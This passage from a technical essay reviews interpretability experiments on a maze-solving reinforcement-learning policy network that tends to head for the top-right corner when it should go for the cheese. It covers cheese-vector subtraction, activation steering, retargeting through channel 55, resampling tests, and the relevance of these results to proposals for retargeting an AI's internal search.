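The team built a maze editor and used it to change one distance while keeping the others fixed. The small diagrams below show the idea, with D for the decision square and C for the cheese:

```
1          2            3

D          D . .        D . . . . . C
.          # # .
C          C . .
```

In diagram 1, the cheese is two steps from the decision square and two squares away in a straight line. In diagram 2, the straight-line distance is still two squares, but the path is six steps long. In diagram 3, the path is still six steps long, and the straight-line distance increases to six squares.

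Mini and colleagues show a maze before and after an edit like the one that turns diagram 1 into diagram 2. With the longer path, the mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese, although the cheese is no farther in a straight line from the decision square or the corner. The researchers say such edits reliably had this effect, but do not give a count. They measured the effect by the probability that the mouse's first step from the decision square is towards the cheese. This probability does not depend on how often the mouse strays later, so path distance does seem to influence the choice itself.

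Edits that change only the straight-line distance to the cheese, as between diagrams 2 and 3, gave mixed results and are harder to make. In diagram 3 the cheese is six columns farther right and two rows higher than in diagram 2, which brings it closer to the top-right corner in most mazes. Unless the experimenter compensates for this elsewhere, the edit also changes the cheese's distance to the corner, which is the feature that matters most. Straight-line distance therefore has the least experimental support as well as the weakest statistical effect.

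Mini and colleagues give two examples concerning the distance between the cheese and the corner. In one maze, the mouse makes a detour of four squares on its way to the top right to pick up the cheese. In another, the cheese is two squares from the mouse's starting point in the bottom-left corner, but the mouse leaves it and heads for the top right. The cheese it leaves is closer than the cheese it collects, both by path (two steps instead of four) and in a straight line (2 squares instead of about 2.8).

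A mouse that compared discounted path distances should do the reverse. It takes the cheese when d_c − d_k is below some constant. In the second maze d_c is smaller, and d_k should be large because the mouse is still at the start. A mouse that takes the cheese in the first maze should therefore also take it in the second, unless the first maze is so much bigger that its corner is farther from the decision square than the second maze's corner is from the start. The researchers picked these two mazes to illustrate a point, so the pair can't show how common the pattern is, but the regression found the same effect across thousands of mazes that were not hand-picked.

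### Vector fields and other destinations

A recording shows only one run, with randomly sampled moves. To show the whole policy, Ulisse Mini proposed plotting it as a vector field. A program places the mouse on each open square in turn, computes the network's action probabilities there and draws an arrow. The arrow's horizontal component is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical component is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. If the network gives 60% to up, 25% to right and 5% each to down, left and staying put, the arrow extends 0.20 to the right and 0.55 up.

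Following the arrows from the bottom-left corner shows where the mouse will probably go. The plot also covers squares the mouse would seldom reach by itself, so it shows what the mouse would do if moved there. A square without an arrow can mean either that the mouse stays where it is or that it is equally likely to go left or right. The published plots are not a random sample. Mini and colleagues say they chose them for interest and wanted to show competent pursuit of both the cheese and the corner, so cheese-seeking is more common than the plots suggest.

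In a typical plot, the arrows near the cheese lead to it and most of the others lead towards the top right. The pull of the cheese can be quite local. In one maze, the mouse heads for the top-right corner from just three squares north of the cheese. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* examines the same network in mazes without inner walls. Its plots also show the cheese changing only the arrows near it, and they show no clear pull towards the corner when the mouse is in the middle of the maze.

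The plots also show destinations that are neither the cheese nor the corner. In maze 0, which Mini and colleagues use for many of their illustrations, the arrows lead to a spot on the right-hand side, well below the 5×5 region where the cheese appeared in training. In some other mazes they lead to the top centre. The researchers found several such cases but did not report how common they are.

The network may have a third goal, but there are other explanations. The mouse may be aiming for the corner and failing to find the way, which would be a failure of capability. Or it may tend to go up and to the right, which works in most mazes but leads into a side branch in these. Training put little pressure on the network to do better, because the mouse never encountered a top-right region without cheese.

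The regression sorts runs only by whether the mouse reached the cheese, so it is less informative about what the mouse prefers in runs where it didn't.

### Could one fixed objective explain the choices?

The researchers' main argument against a single objective starts from the simple discounting agent described earlier. That agent would respond only to path distances, so it would treat the cheese in diagrams 2 and 3 alike. Straight-line distances do seem to affect the mouse's choice, so the researchers conclude that the mouse is not an agent of this kind.

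Their regression on all six predictive features tests the discounting formula fairly directly. It includes d_c and the path distance from the cheese to the corner, which is d_c + d_k, so it contains everything the formula needs. If the formula were right, straight-line distances should add almost nothing. Instead, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has the largest coefficient, at −2.522. However, the mouse doesn't always head for the exact corner. If it is heading for some other square, d_k measures the path to the wrong place, and a straight-line distance might partly make up for the error. This could explain some of the effect, but it is unlikely to explain why a mouse walks away from cheese two squares from its starting point.

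Turner thinks the result also counts against a common picture of reinforcement learning, in which training selects goals that earn as much reward as possible and the learner's built-in tendencies only break ties. In a comment on the post by Mini and colleagues, he points out that going to the top-right region is not such a goal, since a mouse that gets there still has to find the cheese. If the picture were right, the mouse should have learned to go to the cheese everywhere. A reader replied that he had never seen anyone hold so strong a view, because it would imply that a network which memorized its training data nearly always wins. Another difficulty for Turner's argument is that the pull of the cheese and the pull of the top right together earned the network almost all the available reward in training, so selection by reward alone would hardly have favored a pure cheese-seeker.

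The researchers concede that a cleverer objective might still fit. They sketch an agent that gains some value on every turn according to how close it is to the top-right corner, gains a fixed extra amount while it shares a square with the cheese, does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode, and discounts the future. Let f(e) be the value per turn at a straight-line distance e from the corner, largest (but finite) in the corner itself, and let v be the extra value of the cheese. If one ignores what the agent collects along the way and assumes that it stays where it ends up, it prefers cheese at distance e from the corner when

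d_c − d_k < ln( (v + f(e)) / f(0) ) / ln(1/γ),

where γ is the discount per step, as before. This is the earlier formula with one change: the right-hand side is no longer constant and shrinks as the cheese moves away from the corner. The agent would go out of its way for cheese near the corner and ignore cheese near the start. It would also be less interested in cheese at the end of a long path. Those are the two effects for which the evidence is good. Such an agent might even stop short of the corner in some mazes, if getting there required a long walk back through less valuable squares.

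An internal search would not need the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, so that feature could distinguish the two accounts, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The researchers doubt that a search model would match the mouse's behaviour in detail, but they did not test this. They also argue that a description in terms of shards may be more compact than an objective that needs a peculiar mixture of distances. That preference is reasonable, but it concerns convenience, and a fixed objective that predicted the mouse's choices equally well would remain a viable alternative.

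They also suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves. Economists call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it sets out for one thing and then comes to prefer another without learning anything new. The regression cannot detect this because it considers only one decision in each maze. Vector fields can, but they need careful reading, because a consistent discounting agent can also produce arrows that seem to suggest a change of mind, leading to the cheese from nearby and to the corner from farther away. Such an agent may prefer the corner at the decision square but the cheese from a square deeper in the branch, where the cheese is closer and the corner farther away.

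If the arrows in a branch led towards the cheese near the decision square but back out farther in, the mouse would differ from the simple discounting agent, which would never turn round like that. One could test for this by following the arrows from the decision square to the cheese in a large random sample of mazes and counting the reversals. The researchers report no such count, so their suspicion remains untested.

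## Adding and subtracting the cheese vector and the top-right vector

The mouse's choices alone cannot rule out a fixed objective, so Mini and colleagues also edited the network's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. They wanted to see whether they could remove one influence on the mouse and leave the rest of its behaviour intact.

### Making and subtracting the cheese vector

The researchers take a maze with the mouse on its starting square and run the network on two images of it, one with the cheese and one without. They record the 32,768 activations at the middle layer each time and subtract the second set from the first. The result is the cheese vector. If A(c, s) stands for the activations with the cheese at c and the mouse at s, A(∅, s) for those without cheese, and s₀ for the starting square, then the cheese vector is

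v = A(c, s₀) − A(∅, s₀).

Afterwards the mouse moves through the maze as usual, with the cheese in place. At every step the researchers replace the activations A(c, s) with

A(c, s) + α·v

and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to +1 adds it. The researchers tried other values but found that they made little difference.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, and on the starting square they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector is then (1, 1). Subtracting it on the starting square gives (0, 2), the same result as deleting the cheese from the image, so the edit is trivial there. If the mouse is instead in the top-right corner, and the activations with cheese are (0, 0), subtraction gives (−1, −1). Deleting the cheese might also give (−1, −1) there, but it could just as well give (0, −2).

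In general, subtracting the vector gives

A(c, s) − v = A(∅, s) + [A(c, s) − A(∅, s)] − [A(c, s₀) − A(∅, s₀)].

The first bracket is the difference the cheese makes with the mouse at s, and the second is the difference it makes with the mouse at the start. If they are equal, they cancel, and subtracting the vector gives the later layers exactly the input they would receive in a maze without cheese. Because receptive fields at this layer are limited, the brackets must be equal if the cheese is more than about 17 squares, horizontally or vertically, from both the starting square and the mouse's current square. If the cheese is closer to either square, the brackets can differ, and only an experiment can show how much this matters.

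Mini and colleagues measured how subtracting the cheese vector changed the probability that the mouse's first step from the decision square is towards the cheese, in mazes generated from random seeds 0 to 99. Subtraction cut the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of stepping towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of staying put or turning back hardly changed. The mouse therefore took the other branch rather than becoming generally confused. Subtraction noticeably raised the probability of going for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

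Any large disturbance might stop the mouse from going to the cheese, so the researchers also added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. This wrecked the policy, and the arrows in the vector field became short and pointed in all directions. The direction of the cheese vector therefore matters, not just its size. However, the control is a little unfair, because random numbers spread over the whole layer would disturb many activations that the cheese vector does not change. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect at most about 10×10 of the 16×16 positions in each channel, so at least 60% of the cheese vector's entries are zero.

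### Does the vector hide the cheese or make it less attractive?

The researchers first thought of the vector as a general motivation to seek cheese, which they could turn down by subtracting it. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtraction instead stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular place. The two ideas predict different results in several tests:

| Test | Weaker attraction to cheese in general | Cheese hidden at one place | Result |
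|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | More cheese-seeking | Little change, since the network already detects the cheese | Almost no change |
| Subtract it in another maze with cheese elsewhere | Mouse ignores the cheese | No effect | No effect |
| Subtract it in another maze with cheese in the same place | Mouse ignores the cheese | Mouse ignores the cheese | Mouse ignores the cheese |
| Compare subtraction with deleting the cheese | May differ | Same behaviour | Often the same |

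The transfer tests are the most informative. The cheese vector from maze 0 had no effect in maze 3, where the cheese is elsewhere. It did work in maze 795, where the walls differ in layout and colour but the cheese is in the same position in the image. Vectors often transferred when the cheese was within two squares of its original position in each direction, and usually failed beyond that. Neighbouring activations at this layer are about 1.6 maze squares apart, so two squares is little more than one position on the 16×16 activation grid. A vector that reduced the appeal of cheese in general should not depend so closely on where the cheese is.

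The network's structure also makes a general motivation signal unlikely at this layer, because information about the cheese has not yet spread across the whole map.

The results of adding the vector are weaker evidence. In many mazes the mouse already went for the cheese with high probability, which left little room for an increase. A motivation signal could also have been at its maximum strength already. In the network trained with n = 6, Turner found that adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in maze 0, so extra evidence of cheese is not always redundant.

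To compare subtraction with deletion, the researchers plotted the vector field for a maze without cheese next to the one for the same maze with cheese and the cheese vector subtracted. The two were nearly identical in mazes 0 and 12 but differed in maze 7 and a few others. The researchers concluded that hiding the cheese approximates the effect of subtraction well, but not completely. The equation above may explain the exceptions. Maze 7 is a simple U-shape in which the mouse is probably never far from the cheese, so the two brackets need not cancel.

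Turner tried subtracting the vector at every available layer and chose the middle layer because the result there looked interesting. A reader who commented on the work of Mini and colleagues suggested that comparing layers could show where planning starts. Subtraction at the input erases the cheese from the picture, and it should keep working in any layer that is still decoding the image. The network would then begin to plan its moves at the layer where subtraction stops working. But that failure would not be specific to planning. Subtraction fails wherever the effect of the cheese depends on the position of the mouse, and a simple rule such as "turn towards cheese that is close" needs that dependence as much as a search does.

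Turner and others soon used the same kind of subtraction on pairs of prompts to steer language models, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Researchers still steer them by adding a vector at a single layer, as in *VERS* (2026).

A limitation of the method helps explain what the cheese vector contains. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to walk to a goal by an upper or a lower route, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. They averaged the activations over runs along each route and added the difference between the averages. The network took the upper route 43% of the time before the edit and 41% afterwards. A vector built from gradients, which measure how each activation affects the probability of the chosen action, raised the figure to 82%.

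The first vector failed because the activations of a network without memory depend only on its current input. At the fork, they are the same whichever way the agent then goes, so subtracting one run from the other gives zero. Any differences come from squares the agent reaches after it has chosen. The maze network has no memory either, so comparing runs in which the mouse chose the cheese with runs in which it chose the corner would have the same problem. The cheese vector avoids this by comparing activations for the same maze with and without cheese. It therefore captures the effects of adding cheese to the image, which may include information about where the cheese is and anything the network has already computed from it.

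### The top-right vector

A colleague told Turner that if the method were as general as he hoped, there should be more than one such vector in the maze network. His earlier attempts to find others had failed. Grietzer had noticed, however, that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the open squares extended closer to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore edited a maze to add a corridor leading to that corner, kept the mouse on its starting square and left the cheese alone. The top-right vector is

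t = A(edited maze) − A(original maze).

(The formula printed in the 2023 paper has the two mazes in the opposite order and removes the cheese from one of them, but the paper's illustration and Turner's own description agree with the version here.)

In maze 0, the mouse normally stops well below the top-right corner. Adding the top-right vector made it turn up instead of down in the last column and go all the way to the top. Adding the vector also brought the mouse to the corner in mazes 2 and 22. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that it raised the probability of stepping towards the corner at the decision square. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and there was none in maze 1, which is 3×3.

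In maze 0, editing with half the vector had a minor effect, and editing with the full vector had a strong one. Using five or ten times the vector added little, and the mouse still behaved reasonably, but at twenty times the mouse tended to go down or left everywhere.

These results count against the idea that the mouse stops short because it cannot find the way to the corner. The top-right vector from maze 0 also took the mouse to the corner in maze 2. That vector contains no information about the walls of maze 2, so the later layers must already have been able to guide the mouse there. This is only weak evidence about route-finding in general, because the correction can be as small as turning the other way in the last column.

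Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents a priority for going to the top-right corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises it. A reader of Turner's post proposed that the vector instead changes how the network represents the maze. The two images differ only in whether an open path leads to the extreme corner, so adding the vector may have the same effect as showing the network such a path.

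The transfer results favour the second explanation. When Turner added the vector from maze 1 in maze 60, which is much larger, the mouse went to the centre of the maze rather than the top right. The generator places small mazes in the middle of the grid, so the top right of maze 1 is near the centre of the image. The mouse's path is therefore consistent with a signal tied to a place in the image, but not with a general priority for the top right. The transfer to maze 28 fits less well, because the vector from maze 0 pushed the mouse up and then right but didn't quite get it to the corner.

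Subtracting the top-right vector had no visible effect in mazes 0 and 2, and over the 100 mazes it did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner. Turner could not explain this, or why adding the cheese vector did so little. Both results would make sense if the vectors carry local information about the maze. Adding the cheese vector would then signal cheese where the network already detects it, and subtracting the top-right vector would remove the signal for a path that the maze does not have. One could test this by subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that does have a path to the extreme corner, where it should make the mouse less likely to head there.

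The two vectors also work together. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same maze, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other. This is less surprising given that each vector can be nonzero only within about nine squares of the change that produced it, so when the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors mostly change different activations.

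### Would a searching network respond differently?

These results fit well with shard theory's idea that the network has separate pulls towards the cheese and the top right, since the researchers could remove the first and strengthen the second independently. But a network with a fixed objective would also head elsewhere if an edit hid the cheese from it.

The top-right vector is open to the same objection. The reader who proposed that it changes the apparent maze gave the example of a mouse that values a square by its column number plus its row number, plus 10 if the mouse has found the cheese. Suppose the cheese is in column 2, row 8, and the best other square the mouse can reach is in column 12, row 5. The cheese square is worth 20 and the other 17, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If an edit makes the network respond as though a path led to column 12, row 12, that square is worth 24 and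 the mouse goes there instead, even though its objective has not changed.

Measuring how the vector's effect varies with distance could separate some of these possibilities. If the top-right vector multiplied the corner's value V_k in the discounting formula by some factor q, the threshold for d_c − d_k would fall by ln q / ln(1/γ), which is the same number of steps in every maze. A contextual influence would not necessarily shift the threshold by a constant amount. The published results give the change in probability over 100 mazes but do not relate it to distance.

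The transfer of the cheese vector to maze 795 is more informative about search, because it limits where in the network a search could take place. Subtracting the vector from maze 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795 as well. If the early layers had spread a signal from the cheese or filled in dead ends, the vector would have contained traces of maze 0's corridors, and subtracting it in maze 795 would have removed the wrong traces and left the right ones. The result suggests that at the middle layer the network has recorded where the cheese is but has done little to connect it with the walls around it. Eight of the fifteen convolutions come before that point, so a search for a route would have to fit mostly into the remaining seven and the dense layers. The researchers published only this one successful transfer, and a test over many pairs of mazes would make the limit much firmer.

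## Channels that track the cheese, and steering the mouse by editing them

Subtracting the cheese vector shows that the middle layer carries information about the cheese, but not which parts of the layer carry it, because the vector can change more than ten thousand activations at once. Grietzer looked for those parts with a tool Turner built, which redraws a channel's activations whenever someone edits the maze. He found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When he moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it.

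### Eleven channels out of 128

Grietzer and Turner then examined all 128 channels and picked out eleven that follow the cheese. Mini and colleagues list these as channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Grietzer and Turner judged by eye, so someone else might have chosen a slightly different set. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at the first layer of one of the maze networks and found channels that respond to walls, passages and corners, but none that clearly singles out the mouse or the cheese. The network seems to compute its cheese signal in the seven convolutions that follow.

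A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so the channels can track the cheese even in parts of the maze where it never appeared in training. If the mouse ignores displaced cheese that the middle layer has already detected, later layers must be weakening the cheese's influence.

Grietzer also set all of channel 55 to zero and compared vector fields in dozens of mazes. This slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's pursuit of the cheese, and he noticed no other effect. One would expect a small effect if ten other channels carry much the same information.

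### Swapping in activations from other mazes

A channel that tracks the cheese might also carry information about nearby walls or the mouse. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, which replaces some activations with those the network computes on another maze. The idea comes from causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. If part of a network depends on only one feature of the input, randomizing everything else that part receives does not change what the network does.

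To test whether the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, the researchers take a maze, A, and generate another, B, with different walls but with the cheese at the same position in the image. They run the network on B and store the values of the eleven channels. Then they run it on A with the mouse on each open square in turn, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values, leave the other 117 unchanged and let the later layers run. If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, the mouse should behave as before. The researchers then repeat the procedure with a maze B that has its cheese elsewhere, which should change the mouse's behaviour.

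Across 200 mazes, swapping in the channels from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. At that square, these channels therefore contribute mainly the position of the cheese. The swap also carries over information about the other maze's walls and mouse position, and either could account for the 11%.

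It is hard to judge whether 40% is a lot, because Mini and colleagues do not report how often the most probable action changes when the cheese itself is moved. In many mazes it would not change, since the mouse would take the same branch wherever the cheese was. The other 117 channels also still come from a maze with the cheese in its original place, and any information they carry about that location would counteract the swap.

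A broader measure gave weaker results. For the first 30 mazes, the researchers computed how much the action probabilities changed on average over all open squares:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the randomly chosen channels, the position of the cheese in maze B made no clear difference, which suggests that they carry little information about it. For the cheese-tracking channels it did make a difference, but 70% of the average change remained when the cheese was in the same place. If these channels carried only the position of the cheese, that remaining change of 0.88% should have been close to zero. Mini and colleagues concede that the results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis implies.

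They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on behaviour in general. To check this, they compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with cheese in the same place and by 0.31% with cheese elsewhere, while resampling channel 52 changed them by 0.06% in both cases. A stronger general influence could explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but not why it is so far from zero.

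Their other explanation is that averaging over all squares hides the changes that matter. Suppose a swap makes the mouse certain to go right at a fork where it was certain to go up, and changes nothing else. The mouse ends up somewhere different, but in a 25×25 maze with 337 open squares the average change is only 0.3%. Tiny shifts on squares the mouse never visits can easily produce a larger average. A reader made the same criticism and proposed weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there. The test at the decision square is a cruder version of this, and it gave a clearer result than the average did.

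The researchers also show what the mouse does after a swap, with three examples for most maze sizes. The mouse usually went to the top-right corner when maze B's cheese was there, but when the cheese was in the bottom right, it mostly ignored that location and still headed for the top right. The mouse often does the same when real cheese is far from the training region.

### Moving the target by hand

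Turner guessed that he could move the mouse by moving the positive values in channel 55. To do this he set a single activation to a high value and let the rest of the network run as usual. Here is a simplified version of the edit, on a 4×4 grid instead of the real 16×16 one:

```
      before                      after

-0.2 -0.2 -0.2 -0.2        -0.2 -0.2 -0.2  5.5
-0.2 -0.2 -0.2 -0.2        -0.2 -0.2 -0.2 -0.2
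-0.2  0.6 -0.2 -0.2        -0.2  0.6 -0.2 -0.2
-0.2 -0.2 -0.2 -0.2        -0.2 -0.2 -0.2 -0.2
```

The cheese is where the activation is 0.6, and the edit adds a much stronger activation in the top right. The mouse then often walks to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese, even though the edit changes only one of 32,768 activations. Before the results came out, one reader who answered Turner's questionnaire gave a 50% chance that the network contained a marker of this kind.

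The negative values seem to matter little. When the team set the channel to −0.2 everywhere except at the target, the mouse responded in much the same way, though its attraction to the real cheese was slightly weaker. A ReLU removes negative values before the next convolutions, so they can influence later layers only through the residual connection that bypasses those convolutions.

The edit does not always work. In maze 0, which the researchers used to choose the value of 5.5, it works reliably for targets in the top half and less well for those in the bottom half. It had little effect in one of three random mazes that the team posted without selecting them for good results. In some mazes the edit leaves the mouse's most probable path unchanged.

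To measure success, Mini and colleagues use what they call the normalized path probability. If the direct route from the mouse's starting square to the target has t steps, and the network gives the correct move a probability of p₁ on the first square, p₂ on the second and so on, the score is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_t)^(1/t).

This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, and taking the t-th root makes scores for near and distant targets comparable. The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes, edited the network to aim at each open square in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. They give only heatmaps and plots for the unedited network, not an average, so readers cannot tell from these two figures how much the edits added.

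These scores are useful for comparing edits that steer the mouse to the same squares, but they are a poor guide to how often the mouse reaches them. A mouse that makes the correct move with a probability of 0.65 on every square has a chance of only about 0.0002 of walking 20 steps without an error. If it simply stays where it is the other 35% of the time, though, it always arrives in the end. A mouse that makes the correct move 98% of the time on nineteen squares but only 2% of the time at one fork has a higher score, 0.81, but completes the direct walk in only 1.4% of attempts.

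Retargeting gets harder away from the mouse's usual route. The researchers measured how many steps each target was from the main path, which runs from the start to the top-right corner, this time editing the seven most effective channels. The average score was about 0.9 for targets on the path, below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away, and about 0.2 for the most distant ones, which is what a mouse would score by choosing among its five actions at random. Part of each route runs along the main path, where the network usually makes the correct move anyway, so in the side branches the mouse must often have been heading back toward the main path. Even so, the edited network scored higher on average than the unedited one at every distance.

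Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has mechanisms for seeking cheese beyond the eleven channels. That is plausible, but the edits also imitate cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations across several positions and channels, whereas the edits set one number per channel. The grid is also too coarse for an edit to single out a square exactly. A better test would be to place cheese on the target, record all eleven channels and copy them into a run without cheese. If real cheese still worked better, the difference would have to come from the other 117 channels.

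The size of the edit is another reason for caution, because 5.5 is about nine times the normal value of channel 55 at the cheese. An edit that large may redirect the mouse through a mechanism that the network never uses in ordinary play. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, which summarizes a study from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes the same problem in a related agent. That agent, a smaller network of the same general design, plays Heist, a Procgen game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. Setting activations at one position to chosen values could redirect the agent, but most of the values that worked were higher than 99.9% of those in normal play. Setting activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze stays within the normal range, and this sent the agent into the remaining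 arm every time.

Resampling provides this safer kind of evidence for the cheese network because every value it inserts comes from a real maze. Editing all eleven channels is gentler than editing channel 55 alone and works better. So the mouse's response probably does not depend on extreme values, although they make it easier to see.

In the Heist agent, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but at different levels. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could change which target the agent took first. With no edit, it took the blue key first 93% of the time; with 4.8 added, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Channels devoted to a single target may therefore be a product of training with only one kind of target, and other agents may not have them.

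### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to seek it?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on their post asked why they did not call it a belief about where the cheese is. He argued that moving the cheese should change an agent's picture of the world but need not change its motivation. On this account, editing channel 55 gives the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is without changing its goals.

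Turner replied that he counts a change in where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is as a change in its cheese-seeking motivation. By motivation he means whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally coincides with the cheese, and that includes channel 55. He added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation, so someone who examines them one at a time can always ask where the motivation really is.

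This is a fair point about what to expect inside a network, but it makes the word "motivation" very broad. On Turner's definition, the filters that first detect yellow pixels would also be part of the motivation, since the mouse would not go to the cheese without them. The distinction between belief and motivation is useful because it separates two ways of changing behaviour. Turning up a thermostat's dial and putting ice on its sensor both make it heat the room further, but only turning the dial changes the temperature it is set to reach.

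Grietzer's more specific reason is that channels such as 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's position, but each seems to start a computation that encourages pursuit under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while edits to channel 42 work only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini also traced how much each activation contributes to the output and found that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. If all eleven channels fed a single estimate of the cheese's position, they would probably be more interchangeable.

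Shard theory predicts something like this, a pull towards cheese with several parts that have different triggers. The evidence is still thin. The team said they did not understand how to use channel 42 reliably or how the later layers use any of these channels. Networks also often encode the same thing several times with varying quality, so channel 42 might be a less reliable position signal that the later layers have learned to use only in some places.

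The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts but doubted that changing beliefs would control a capable agent. Changing an agent's beliefs can redirect it while its plans are simple, but once they are complicated, nobody could reliably work out which false belief would make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. Editing its values might achieve this, if a separate part holds them, such as a utility function. Turner agreed and said he was less interested in controlling advanced AI this way than in learning how training builds motivations.

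Successful retargeting doesn't show whether the network plans routes or follows heuristics, because a network that planned routes to the cheese would also send the mouse to the wrong place if an edit gave it a false location. The failures are more informative. If the value in channel 55 set how strongly the mouse is drawn to a place, a value nine times the normal one should overcome much of its reluctance to leave the main route. If the channel only encodes a location, the edit should fail in the places where the mouse also tends to ignore real cheese, because other parts of the network determine whether it goes there. The results are closer to the second pattern. The mouse often ignores edited targets far from its usual route, and when the swapped-in channels signal cheese in the bottom right, it mostly heads for the top right.

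Trim and Grayston offer some independent support for separating the two. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the image affects the network's output. In a maze where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary, the map was bright around the cheese, but the mouse's preferred first step led away from it. To test whether the mouse was treating the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese, they tried a maze where it started in the corner with an easy path to the cheese on its left. The network gave less than a 10% probability to moving left. In these mazes, information about the cheese affected the output, but the mouse did not pursue the cheese. These are only a few hand-made examples, and a saliency map does not show whether the cheese made a move more or less likely.

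Another test would use the network's estimate of future reward. A belief should inform more than one kind of output, so if channel 55 holds something like a belief about the cheese's position, moving its signal to a distant square should lower the estimated reward as well as redirect the mouse. If the edit changed only the mouse's direction, "belief" would be a poor description.

### What the failures imply about search

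Even if channel 55 only encodes a location, the computation that uses it could be a search or a set of heuristics. The decline with distance from the main path fits both accounts. Heuristics could produce it through a pull that weakens away from familiar territory. A mouse that planned its routes and discounted future rewards would also refuse long detours, because a target's distance from the main path is its path distance from the decision square, d_c in the discounting formula given earlier.

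To separate them, one would compare targets that have the same path distances but lie at different straight-line distances from the top-right corner. The researchers scored every open square in 100 mazes, so their data would allow this comparison, but the published plots use only path distance.

Turner estimated that editing about eleven activations could send the mouse to the top-left corner of the largest mazes 50% of the time, and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time, but said he had not run the numbers. The maze generator is symmetric between these two corners, so averaged over many mazes, they are equally far from the mouse's starting square and from the top-right corner, both in steps and in a straight line. Neither discounting nor a pull that fades with distance could therefore produce such a gap. If the gap is real, the network probably has a directional bias, such as a stronger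 tendency to go up than to go right, which would fit a heuristic better than a planned route.

The experiment also relates to a proposal for controlling advanced AI, which John Wentworth set out in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general search process that takes a target as input, as well as internal concepts that match human ones. Researchers would then find the search process and the concept they want the AI to pursue, and set that concept as the target. This would remove the risk that training instils the wrong goal, although someone would still have to choose a good one. *The pointer resolution problem*, a later essay, objects that the AI's version of the concept might be very fuzzy.

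In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one reader doubted that trained systems would contain such a process, because heuristics need much less computation than search. He also argued that an efficient search depends on heuristics that suit only its usual goal. Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on specialized estimates of who is winning. These estimates would be useless if the goal were instead to own as many pawns as possible.

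Wentworth answered with an example from mazes. The search algorithm A* adds the steps taken to reach each square to an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the squares with the lowest totals first. Ignoring the walls gives a usable estimate, the straight-line distance to the target. This works for any pair of squares, so the heuristic would still be useful if the target changed.

His example complicates the evidence from the mouse's behaviour by showing that a genuine search can use straight-line distance. If the maze network ran something like A* and its few layers cut the search short, it would do worst on targets that look close but need a long detour. That should be true in every part of the maze. Nothing about such a search would by itself make it do better near the top right, where the cheese was during training.

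Retargeting in the maze network falls short of what Wentworth describes. If the network ran a general search with a slot for its target, editing that slot should send the mouse to any square, largely regardless of where it usually goes. Editing channel 55 works for nearby squares and squares close to the main route, but less well elsewhere. The channel can also specify only a place. No one has found an activation that makes the mouse avoid the cheese, or visit the corner first and the cheese afterwards. Somewhere after the middle layer, the network must combine the channel's signal with the walls and the mouse's position to choose a move, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looks for that step in channels of the last convolutional layer.

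## How the late layers turn cheese and walls into a direction

At the middle layer, the network holds the position of the cheese but seems to have done little to connect it with the walls. The next seven convolutions and two dense layers turn this information into a direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a student project from July 2023, studied these later layers, starting from the output end. It examined why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and first looked for parts of the network that respond to the direction of the cheese.

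### Two mazes that differ by one wall

The author made a pair of mazes that differ only in the position of one wall. In one maze the way to the cheese starts upwards, and in the other it starts to the right. Here is a pair of this kind in miniature:

```
up              right

. . . . C       . . . # C
. # # # #       . # # # .
. # . # .       . # . # .
. # . # .       . # . # .
M . . . .       M . . . .
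```

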